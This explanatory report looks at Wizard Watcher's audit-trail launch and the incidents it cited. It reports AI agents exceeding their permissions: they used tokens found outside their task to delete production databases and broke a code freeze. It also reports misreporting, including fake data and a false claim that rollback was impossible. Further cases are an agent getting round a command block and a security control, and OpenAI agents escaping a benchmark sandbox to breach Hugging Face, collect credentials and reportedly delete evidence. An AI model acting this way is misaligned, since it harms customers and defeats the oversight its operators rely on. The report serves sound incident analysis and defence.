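# AI agents that wiped databases and attacked Hugging Face, and the audit trail Wizard Watcher launched in response

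## What did Wizard Watcher announce?

In November 2026, the company Wizard Watcher launched a product that records the actions of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop and can use software tools to edit files, run commands or send requests to other computers. A record of such actions is usually called an audit trail. It lists who or what took each action, in time order, and other people can check it later. In its launch release, the company cited incidents in which agents wiped databases and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

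The only firm facts about the launch are the month, the kind of product and the two kinds of incident. The exact day, the price and the intended customers remain unclear, as do how the product captures an agent's actions and whether it can stop them as well as record them. A London company with a similar name, Wizard Cyber, launched a product called CYBERSHIELD AI in the same month. The similar name and timing are not evidence that the two are one company, and the features of CYBERSHIELD AI are not evidence of what Wizard Watcher's product does.

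Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had logged 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including database deletions and computer intrusions. The two kinds of incident that Wizard Watcher chose differ in who runs the agents, which matters to anyone considering such a product. An agent that wipes a company's database is usually one the company itself deployed, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to someone else. A business that records its own agents will therefore have an account of a deletion they cause, but it will have an account of an attack like the one on Hugging Face only if its own agents carried it out.

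### What comparable products record

Several companies launched similar products in the months before November. Those products show what buyers can already get, but they aren't evidence of what Wizard Watcher sells.

FriskAI, a startup that launched in August 2026, sells software that runs alongside an agent and logs what the agent does with its tools. According to SiliconANGLE's *FriskAI launches with $3.6M to show enterprises what their AI agents are* (2026), each entry records the arguments the agent sent (the details of a request, such as the name of the file to open) and the response. Such a log is useful because reading an agent's code beforehand does not reveal what it will do. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote, but an agent with the same task can take a different path when its inputs or tools change.

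Some logs record more than tool use. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent that investigates faults in computer systems, lists nine types of event, from the user's message to the agent's answer. They include the text the model generated and any approvals, so after an accident an operator can find out whether the agent acted on its own or waited for a person to agree.

Some products that audit AI agents are cheap, and many are free. *Codenotary launches AgentMon Start for small businesses* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a starting price of 15 dollars per user per month for a product that tracks agents' behaviour and spending in software development and includes policy controls and audit records. Agent Security Index's directory *Agent audit & observability* (2026), last updated on 9 November, lists 13 tools, ten of which are open source or have an open-source edition. Agentmetry,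 one of the free tools, can also block an action before it runs, and it links its records together so that later tampering shows. A new company therefore needs to offer more than logging, and it is unclear what more, if anything, Wizard Watcher offers.

### Agents, credentials and databases

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers put an ordinary program around the model. Suppose a small firm wants to know why its booking page loads slowly. The program sends the model that task and a list of tools, with the inputs each tool takes. The model outputs text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a query to run on the bookings database. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished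 or the program stops it.

Each action the agent takes this way is a tool call. The surrounding program carries out every call, so it is a convenient place to keep a log. But the entries can mislead readers about how much each call did. Reading one line of a file and starting a script that deletes ten thousand records can each appear as one entry.

The program can ask a person before it runs a tool call, or it can run the call without asking. Many agents run without pauses because speed is much of their appeal. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, describes the Hugging Face attack to lay readers as technology acting without human guidance. That description is fair if it isn't taken to mean that the agent started itself. People choose the task, supply the tools and start the agent, even when they take no part in the steps that follow.

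A tool call to another system usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act there. The other system checks the credential, but not why the request was made or whether a person or an agent sent it. A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. In the booking example, the agent needs a credential that can read the bookings table and measure how long queries take. If a developer has left a second token in a nearby file, and that token can delete the whole database, an agent that finds it can use it.

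Stolen credentials work as well as legitimate ones, so Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to rotate their access tokens, which means replacing them so that any copies of the old ones stop working. Agents can also leak credentials themselves. Mawson describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and split the key into pieces to get it past security controls.

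Logs are also less useful if an agent uses an engineer's token, because the database's own log will then show the engineer deleting the data. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argued that an agent needs its own account, the narrowest permissions that will do, and a real-time audit trail. Security teams have long recommended separate accounts and narrow permissions for ordinary programs, so the advice doesn't depend on Rose's view that an agent is a new kind of identity, "one that thinks rather than executes".

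The database in these stories is generally a production database, the live one that a business runs on. Developers normally test changes on a separate copy, where a mistake wastes an afternoon. A mistake in production can erase the firm's customer, order and booking records at once. An agent wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds, the figure in ITPro's headline.

How much data a firm can recover after a deletion depends on how old its backups are and who or what can access them. A backup is a copy of the data from an earlier moment, and it restores only what existed then. If the last backup was made at midnight and an agent deletes the database at four in the afternoon, sixteen hours of bookings are missing. If the same credential allows the agent to delete both the database and its backups, one or a few bad tool calls may remove both.

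### Sandboxes and Hugging Face

To see what an agent will do without risking live systems, developers run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside. A strict sandbox has no internet connection and holds no real credentials. But many tasks need software from the internet, so people often leave some opening, which the agent could use to get out.

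Developers upload models and datasets to Hugging Face for others to download. The company's servers process these datasets, even when they come from strangers. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the attacker's agents uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited weaknesses in the processing software. The breach reached some internal databases and service credentials, which programs use to log in to one another.

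The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) says that an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of tasks for measuring hacking skill), then used stolen credentials to run code on Hugging Face's production systems.

### What a launch release can prove

A launch release is an advertisement in the form of a news story. The company writes it, and a newswire distributes it. For example, Arcjet (2026), another security company, is the named author of the PR Newswire page for its September launch. The page is headed "correction", which shows that even a company's own account can need fixing within a day or so.

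A release like Wizard Watcher's is good evidence of what a company claims to sell and when it began to claim it. If it gives a price, customers can hold the company to it. It is poor evidence that the product works, because nobody without a stake in the answer has tried it. The release shows that Wizard Watcher thought the deletions and the Hugging Face attack would help sell an audit trail, but it is weak evidence of what happened in either. That has to come from people who were there or who investigated.

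Press coverage of a release does not necessarily provide independent confirmation. The Datatech Times' *Airrived launches Agentic Observability control plane for AI agents* (2026) is unusually open about this. According to a note with the article, an AI editorial assistant drafted it from the company's announcement, and an editor then checked and approved it. The editor may well have caught errors, but a claim that appears in both the announcement and the article still has only one source.

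The sources on the Hugging Face attack are better, but they also vary in reliability. Hugging Face is an authoritative source on its own machines. It had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and used AI agents to analyze them. It has less direct knowledge of what happened inside OpenAI's sandbox. Secondhand accounts also differ in how much they claim. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit for security professionals, calls this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, while Axios wrote that it appeared to be one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack. Axios's wording is safer, because whether the attack was the first depends on what counts as autonomous.

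Like Wizard Watcher, other companies used the attack to sell their products. Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Waxell reasonably pointed out that Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack only because it had recorded the events, then offered its own tracing software as an answer to agents that run without constraints. That software works only if a developer adds it to an agent's code, which a company running a test could do but a hostile outsider would not.

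Vendors can also misreport the events. NeuralTrust told its readers that Hugging Face had suffered "two entirely separate incidents" in one week, one caused by an outside attacker and the other by an AI system that had escaped its controls. NeuralTrust probably counted one event twice, since the Cloud Security Alliance describes a single attack and Elastic also ties the intrusion to OpenAI's test. Customers who relied on NeuralTrust's post would have worried about an outside attacker, though no one has shown there was one.

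It is clear which attack Wizard Watcher's release most likely refers to, but it is unclear which deletions the company had in mind, because agents have wiped more than one database. This report therefore uses the best-documented cases as examples, including PocketOS.

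## Which databases have AI agents wiped, and how?

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use for bookings, payments and customer records. PocketOS was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in an X post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, has confirmed the central facts but disagrees with Crane about some of the causes.

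### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, the company's test copy of its system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. This means roughly that the login details in one place didn't match what another part of the system expected. Without asking which details were right, the agent set out to delete a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, although nobody had told it to delete anything.

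The agent needed a credential for that, and according to Crane, it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web addresses for its services. The token also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. Crane didn't know this, and he says Railway didn't warn him when he created the token.

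The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the volumeDelete command and the identifier of a volume. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Crane reported that the deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could realistically have stepped in.

The volume's backups disappeared too. Crane found a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but he considered the warning buried. As far as he could tell that weekend, the newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old.

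When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it produced what he calls a confession. The text began with a rule against guessing, in capital letters. According to this account, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. The text also quoted a rule against running destructive "git" commands unless the user requests them. Crane wrote that these rules were consistent with Cursor's standard instructions and with PocketOS's own.

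This text is weaker evidence than Crane suggests. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat the details cautiously because some came from the chatbot itself. When someone asks a model to explain an action, it writes new text to fit the conversation, including any accusation in the question. Railway has published the request that the agent described, so readers can check that part of its account, but they can't check whether anything like a guess took place. The rule about git is also narrower than Crane suggests. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk at a cloud provider is not a git command. The agent's text treated the deletion as a worse case of the same thing, which is a sensible reading, but PocketOS doesn't seem to have had a rule that plainly covered it.

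On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of who they were. Three months of bookings and new sign-ups were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their schedules from calendars, email confirmations and payment histories held by Stripe, a payments company. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them.

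### How Railway got the data back

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than thirty hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on the three-month-old copy.

On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper both said the recovery took 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch directly, by which time PocketOS's customers had been without recent records for more than a day.

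Railway could do this because it had copies that Crane couldn't see. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so Crane reasonably but wrongly believed he had lost three months of data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again with all its data.

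Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but it covered only volumes deleted in the website's dashboard. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing those volumes, and customers could undo the deletion until then. Deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A Railway employee explained this difference in a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*, where a customer had asked for help with a volume that disappeared around 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

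Within a week of the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API would now also take 48 hours to become final. In another post, Abdelwahab uses simplified code to show that Railway's software calculates when the deletion should take effect and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion, rather than erasing it immediately. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

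With this change, if an agent sent the same request with the same token, Crane would have two days to reverse it. He would have noticed in time because his customers couldn't work, but a company that lost an archive it opens once a month might not notice that soon.

The delay also doesn't reduce the token's permissions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so each one was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab disagrees. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment such as staging. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to create one that was too powerful.

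Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but it isn't clear that one of them would have saved PocketOS. Web addresses for a live service belong to the production environment, so a token for managing them probably needs access to production. Restricting the token to that one project would still have given it access to the production volume. Crane needed a token that could only change web addresses, and none of Railway's three kinds of token was limited that way. Railway did offer permissions that specific through OAuth, a system in which a user approves what an outside app may do, but it had designed that for apps, not for a script on a developer's machine. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread that sungkhum started after reading Crane's post, one user called the scope of the tokens "pretty dangerous".

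### Replit and the code freeze

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent had deleted a database despite a much clearer instruction. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, which its users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. On 17 July, after spending more than $600 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. On the 18th he wrote that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and he then discovered that it had deleted his database.

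Lemkin had declared a code and action freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results when it queried the database and then ran destructive commands on it. The commands deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent could reach this data because the app used one database for everything, although Lemkin had assumed that the version he was experimenting with used a separate copy.

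Two accounts present Lemkin's warnings to the agent in different contexts. According to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capital letters not to change code during the freeze. The Register quotes him on the same eleven warnings just after describing a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. Nobody disputes that the freeze was in force, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged Lemkin's complaints about it.

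Afterwards, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, couldn't restore the database because every version had been destroyed. Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed this, but he tried the rollback anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked. He could also have learned this from Replit's public quick-start guide, where The Stack found a passage explaining that a rollback also reverses changes to the database.

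SaaStr calls the agent's claim about rollback deception, and also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. A simpler explanation for the claim is that the agent, by SaaStr's own account, had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollback. A model can answer confidently about a feature it has no information on. The agent's apology had similar problems. Fortune (2025) quotes it as writing that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days. Some of the data may have taken longer to gather. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, which many news stories repeated, but people commonly say this in apologies and it isn't evidence of what happened inside the model.

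Anyone who has just lost a database should check the platform's documentation or ask its staff before accepting an agent's account of the damage. Lemkin told Fortune he should have challenged the agent's claims.

In a 20 July post that NDTV reproduces, Masad wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and offered Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit's engineers had worked through the weekend to start automatically separating development databases from production ones. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* describes further changes, including a fuller system for restoring earlier versions and better access to documentation for the agent. The company also planned a chat-only mode that would let customers discuss a project without the agent changing anything.

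Of these changes, separating the databases protects data the most, because a mistake the agent makes in development then can't destroy live data. Replit has since said that its agent reads production data through an up-to-date copy that it can't write to. Better documentation makes the agent less likely to give a false answer about recovery. The chat-only mode would have let Lemkin keep planning during his freeze, but SaaStr doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

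### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which has taught data engineering and machine learning to more than 100,000 people. On the night of 26 February 2026, his AI agent destroyed the platform behind the courses, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. A person had approved the command that did the damage. Grigorev described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata.

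Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records everything it has created in a state file, and its destroy command deletes whatever that file lists.

Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the infrastructure that already ran the course platform, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he overruled it. He had also just changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without that file's list of existing infrastructure, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but by then Terraform had created duplicates that needed to be cleaned up.

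In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls telling the agent to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him the list first. While it worked, he copied the Terraform files from his old computer and pointed the agent to them. The agent unpacked them into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one, so Terraform's list of resources now described the real course platform. When some duplicates were awkward to remove one at a time, the agent proposed destroying everything on Terraform's list with a single command. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap, so this seemed logical to him and he let the command run.

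The command deleted the private network, the servers and the database, which held 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. It also deleted the automatic snapshots, which Grigorev had expected to survive. He upgraded his support plan with his cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), adding about 10 percent to his bill. AWS found a snapshot on its side that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

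Grigorev then stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and carries out any deletion himself. He also switched on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database until someone turns the setting off. In case something still goes wrong, he keeps copies that neither Terraform nor the database service manages, and each night a script restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

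The three incidents are useful to compare because the people involved in each have described it in detail, but they don't show how common such deletions are.

| | PocketOS | SaaStr on Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | Fix a routine problem in staging; general rules against guessing and destructive git commands | Change nothing without permission | Delete only the duplicates; leave production alone |
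| **Credential scope** | Everything in the Railway account | Read and write access to the only database | Create and delete all of the platform's infrastructure |
| **Safeguard missing** | Delay on deletions through the API; a token limited to web addresses | Separate production database | Deletion protection; separate setup for the new site |
| **Backup** | Customer's backups appeared to go with the volume; Railway had copies elsewhere | Earlier versions kept by Replit | Snapshots vanished with the database; AWS had a hidden copy |
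| **Recovery** | Within about two days, by Railway | Within about a day, by rollback | After 24 hours, by AWS |

All three owners got their data back, but two of them relied on a copy they hadn't known about. Crane and Grigorev believed for hours that much of their data might be permanently lost, and neither had a recent backup of his own outside the provider's system.

### Why written instructions did not protect the data

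An instruction to an agent is text in the model's input. Developers train models to follow instructions, and models usually do, but an instruction affects only what the model is likely to output. The database or cloud provider never receives the instruction, so it decides whether to allow a tool call based only on the credential.

Lemkin typed the freeze into a conversation, which didn't change the agent's access to the database. The agent could still delete records, so its delete command worked. If Replit had let Lemkin switch the agent to read-only access during the freeze, the same command would have returned an error. Lemkin wrote on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

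Crane argues in his post that system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants enforcement in the token system and at the API. Many of his critics on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, agreed with him on this but on little else. One user distinguished engineering controls, which make an action impossible or much harder, from administrative controls, such as prompts, which tell somebody not to do it. The same user claimed that a model can produce any sequence of words, including one that destroys a company's data. Another replied that this is like expecting a ceiling to disintegrate because its molecules move at random.

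Deleting a production database doesn't seem unlikely enough to ignore, though the second user is right that some outputs are. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a day, and one bad call can lose everything if there is no way to undo it. A small chance of error per call is tolerable for a spelling mistake in a comment, but not for deleting a database.

Some tools put a filter between the model and the outside system to block dangerous commands. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which advertised guardrails that can stop tool calls that might destroy production environments, but they didn't stop this one. Filtering commands is difficult because there are many ways to do the same thing. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which someone blocked the standard command for deleting files. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, couldn't run the command, it wrote a short program that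 deleted the files instead. The story is secondhand but technically unsurprising. Rewriting the command doesn't help if the agent's account has no permission to delete the files.

Crane's main demand was for confirmation before any destructive operation. Several Hacker News users objected that an API exists so that programs can act without a person present. If Railway's API had required the agent to confirm the deletion, the agent would probably have done so. Crane had partly anticipated this problem in his post by calling for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a code sent by text message or email. Critics answered that companies routinely automate deletions for good reasons, and that requiring a person for every deletion would make much of that automation pointless.

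Neither side mentioned that an approval step helps only if the person approving knows what the command will affect. In the DataTalks.Club case, Grigorev saw the destructive command before it finished and could have stopped it, but he let it go ahead because he was wrong about what was on Terraform's list. The approval request therefore needs to name the database and identify it as a production database. One Hacker News user had built something close to this. The API first returns a list of what it would delete and a one-time code, which the caller must send back to proceed. If the code went to a person instead of the agent, this would meet most of Crane's demand.

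Narrow permissions have limits too, because some jobs require permission to delete. Grigorev's agent, for example, was cleaning up duplicates. He could have confined that permission by putting the new site in a separate cloud account. He told Rootly he would do so if he had a larger team, but he thought it was too much work for one person. When an agent does need to delete data, a delay like Railway's is probably the best protection for the effort, because it doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions or a tired person reading a prompt correctly.

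### Was it the agent or the system around it?

The people involved disagree about who was at fault, and their answers tend to suit their own positions. Lemkin blamed the agent, asking how anyone could use Replit in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Cooper also pointed to the agent, but put some distance between it and Railway. In his statement to ABC News, which Leib reports, he described a "rogue customer AI" that someone had "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane and Abdelwahab both report that the agent found the token on a developer's machine, without anyone granting it.

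There is a good case that the agent acted wrongly at PocketOS. While working on a test environment, it searched for a credential unrelated to its task and used it for an irreversible action that nobody had requested. A human contractor who did the same would struggle to defend it by saying that the key worked. Crane also holds Cursor responsible, because the company had advertised protection against this kind of action. He cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a user told Cursor's agent to run nothing and it ran further commands anyway. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the feature that should have prevented this.

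Crane nevertheless thinks Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's, because they were built into its platform and affected every customer with live data there. Masad was similarly critical of his own company, writing that the deletion should never have been possible. Abdelwahab argues in his post that agents have no real sense of how much damage an action can do, and that a person knows staging from production even when the API treats them alike. But he also admits that the API lacked a safeguard the dashboard had, and Tom's Hardware read his post as accepting some of the blame.

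Abdelwahab probably gives people too much credit. As one Hacker News user put it, an engineer could easily have deleted the shared volume, thinking it was only for staging. Railway's earlier support thread shows that a customer could lose a volume through the same API request, and the employee's reply doesn't mention an agent. Abdelwahab is also too confident when he writes that Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent used an old token it found in a file instead, and the newer connection does little good while agents can still delete volumes that way.

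Many Hacker News users blamed Crane himself. They noted that in his long post he faulted two suppliers and an entire industry but never PocketOS, which had left a powerful token in a file and kept no recent backup outside Railway. Others thought this was harsh, because Cursor had promised guardrails and a small company can't check everything it relies on, so it has to trust its suppliers at some point. Both complaints seem fair. Crane couldn't have known about every gap in Railway's API, but keeping a copy of the database with a second provider is old advice and would have worked whatever caused the loss.

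Grigorev reached the opposite conclusion from Lemkin and called the incident "my fault". His judgment carries some weight because he teaches Terraform and had a reputation to protect. He told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production. His agent also behaved better than the agents in the other cases. It had warned him against the shared setup, and he had let the destructive command run.

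*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an AWS outage in December 2025 that, according to the Financial Times, followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool. Amazon attributed the outage to user error. That may be accurate, since engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes, but Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the user rather than the tool.

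The deletion at PocketOS began because of what the agent did, but one request was enough to complete it because of how the systems were designed. The design matters more to a business that uses agents, because the business can quickly replace a token or move a backup but can't retrain Claude. Anthropic, Cursor and Replit have less excuse for treating their agents' behaviour as a given. Whether a better record of the agents' actions would have helped is a separate question, since in all three cases the owner learned within hours what the agent had deleted.

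None of the three owners gave up AI agents afterwards. Lemkin was using Replit again the day after he found the deletion, Grigorev told Rootly that he didn't want to return to working by hand, and Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day.

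## What was done to Hugging Face in July 2026?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents moved through Hugging Face's production systems, collecting credentials and copying private data and code. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability, and they broke in to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face didn't know this when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI added details from its own records in August.

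### Thursday to Monday

The earliest action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. For the first two days the agents stayed outside Hugging Face's production systems. They needed a machine to work from and found one through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left on the internet without a login. By 04:01 they had full control of an outside machine and were running commands on it.

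On Friday, an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the company's site. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agent checked that the accounts could publish material on the platform, then shared the credentials with other agents. The credentials let the agents upload files that Hugging Face's servers would open, but gave them no special access to those servers.

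On Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a server processing it return some of the server's own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Later that day, agents used a second weakness in the processing software to run their own commands on a server, and they eventually ran code on 41 servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions by the agents over the five days, including 1,135 on Friday and 7,677 on Saturday, their busiest day.

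Each server held credentials that the agents could use to reach other systems. One agent gained root access, meaning complete control, on the machine hosting a server it had broken into. Shortly before midnight, it found a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's programs. It used the credential to list about 54 systems it could connect to.

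By early Sunday, less than 13 hours after first running a command on a single server, the agents had high-level access in several clusters. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as administrator control across multiple clusters, but OpenAI's breakdown is more modest. In one cluster, an agent could see what an administrator sees but couldn't change anything. In another, an agent started its own program with access to the underlying machine.

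Over the rest of the weekend and into Monday, the agents gathered credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They also took credentials for its VPN, the private network that protects internal systems from outsiders. Those credentials gave them access to the company's code, and they downloaded four private repositories.

On Monday 13 July, an agent changed the code in a private repository and submitted it as a draft for review. That set off the repository's automatic tests, but the change never became part of any released software. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day. The last agent action it recovered is from 14:14 UTC.

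### What the agents reached

Most Hugging Face users lost nothing, even though the agents had enough access to do a great deal of harm. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, or with a similar test called CyberGym. The agents also read operational records about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or software packages, or on Spaces, the apps hosted on its site.

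OpenAI's report adds that agents copied some private data to public parts of the site. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte CyberGym archive before uploading it. Another copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. It is unclear whether all of this data came from the five datasets that Hugging Face counted.

The stolen credentials were probably Hugging Face's most serious loss, because the agents could have used them to get back in. The company revoked the credentials it knew the agents had taken, began replacing others as a precaution, and rebuilt the machines the agents had controlled.

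Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by researchers from several organizations, describes a list of public web links, discovered in September, in which the agents had stored pieces of their programs. The links had been online for more than two months, and some contained Hugging Face keys. Hugging Face hadn't known about this particular list, but it had revoked all the keys in July, so the copies no longer worked by the time anyone found them.

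The researchers also found that agents had searched Hugging Face's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, for information about their test. They write that none of the details in their report had been public before. This is slightly overstated, because OpenAI had reported a month earlier that its agents got into Hugging Face's messaging platform, but the searches appear not to have been reported before.

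The agents seem to have destroyed very little. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the July timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). He said that every time it sent a destructive request to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. Most of the agents' actions also failed.

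This is reassuring about the cloud services, but the agents did change code in a private repository and start programs in Hugging Face's clusters, and neither action was simulated. Swarm traces also reports attempts to delete evidence.

### How Hugging Face found them

Hugging Face's platform produces a constant stream of security signals, such as unusual logins or programs contacting addresses they don't normally contact, and most are harmless. The company uses a language model to sort them so that staff can concentrate on the few that matter. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credited this system with catching the intrusion by linking several signals together.

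In that disclosure, published on a Thursday, Hugging Face dated the detection to "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July, about two days after the agents first ran commands on a production server. The company also announced that serious alerts would from then on reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend may therefore have slowed its response, though the company didn't say so.

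Once Hugging Face had found the agents, it needed to know everything they had touched. Its best source was the agents' own logs, which staff retrieved from the outside machine the agents had been using as a base. Staff did this while they were stopping the intrusion. The logs listed the commands the agents had run, though the first disclosure described them only as "more than 17,000 recorded events". Staff could compare these commands with Hugging Face's own logs to see what each one had done on its servers.

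Waxell was therefore only partly right that Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack because it had recorded the events. Without the agents' logs, the company would have known much less about the first two days, when most of the activity happened on other people's machines. The logs cover only what Hugging Face retrieved from that base, so the true number of actions is probably higher than 17,613.

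Reading that many entries by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents. They sorted the entries into about 6,280 groups of related actions and worked out what most of the disguised ones did. They used the results to put events in order, separate real damage from decoys and list the credentials the attackers had touched. The list was especially urgent because staff needed it to decide which credentials to revoke first.

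Hugging Face said the analysis took hours instead of days. *We Used AI to Catch the First Confirmed AI Agent Breach* (Gil, 2026) shortens this to one hour, which the company never claimed. The company's own figure probably describes a first pass, since the detailed timeline appeared eleven days after the disclosure.

### What changed after the first disclosure

Hugging Face published its first account within days of the intrusion, while it was still investigating, and acknowledged what it didn't know. The July timeline supplied most of the missing details and corrected one technical point.

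| | Disclosure, 16 July | Timeline, 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | AI agents running on an unknown model | OpenAI's agents |
| **Dates** | "Over a weekend" | 9 to 13 July, including two days of activity elsewhere first |
| **Way in** | Two weaknesses that let a dataset run code | One weakness that exposed files and credentials, and one that ran code |
| **Customers' data** | Still under review | Five datasets and some records of searches |
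| **Source of the log** | Not stated | The agents' own logs, checked against Hugging Face's |

The first weakness exposed production credentials before any agent had run a command on the servers, so Hugging Face would have had to deal with stolen credentials even if the second weakness hadn't existed.

The attacker's identity became public between the two documents. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face soon after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Willison dates this contact to 16 July, while OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating suspicious activity on its own network. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies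 realized that they were probably investigating the same agents, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

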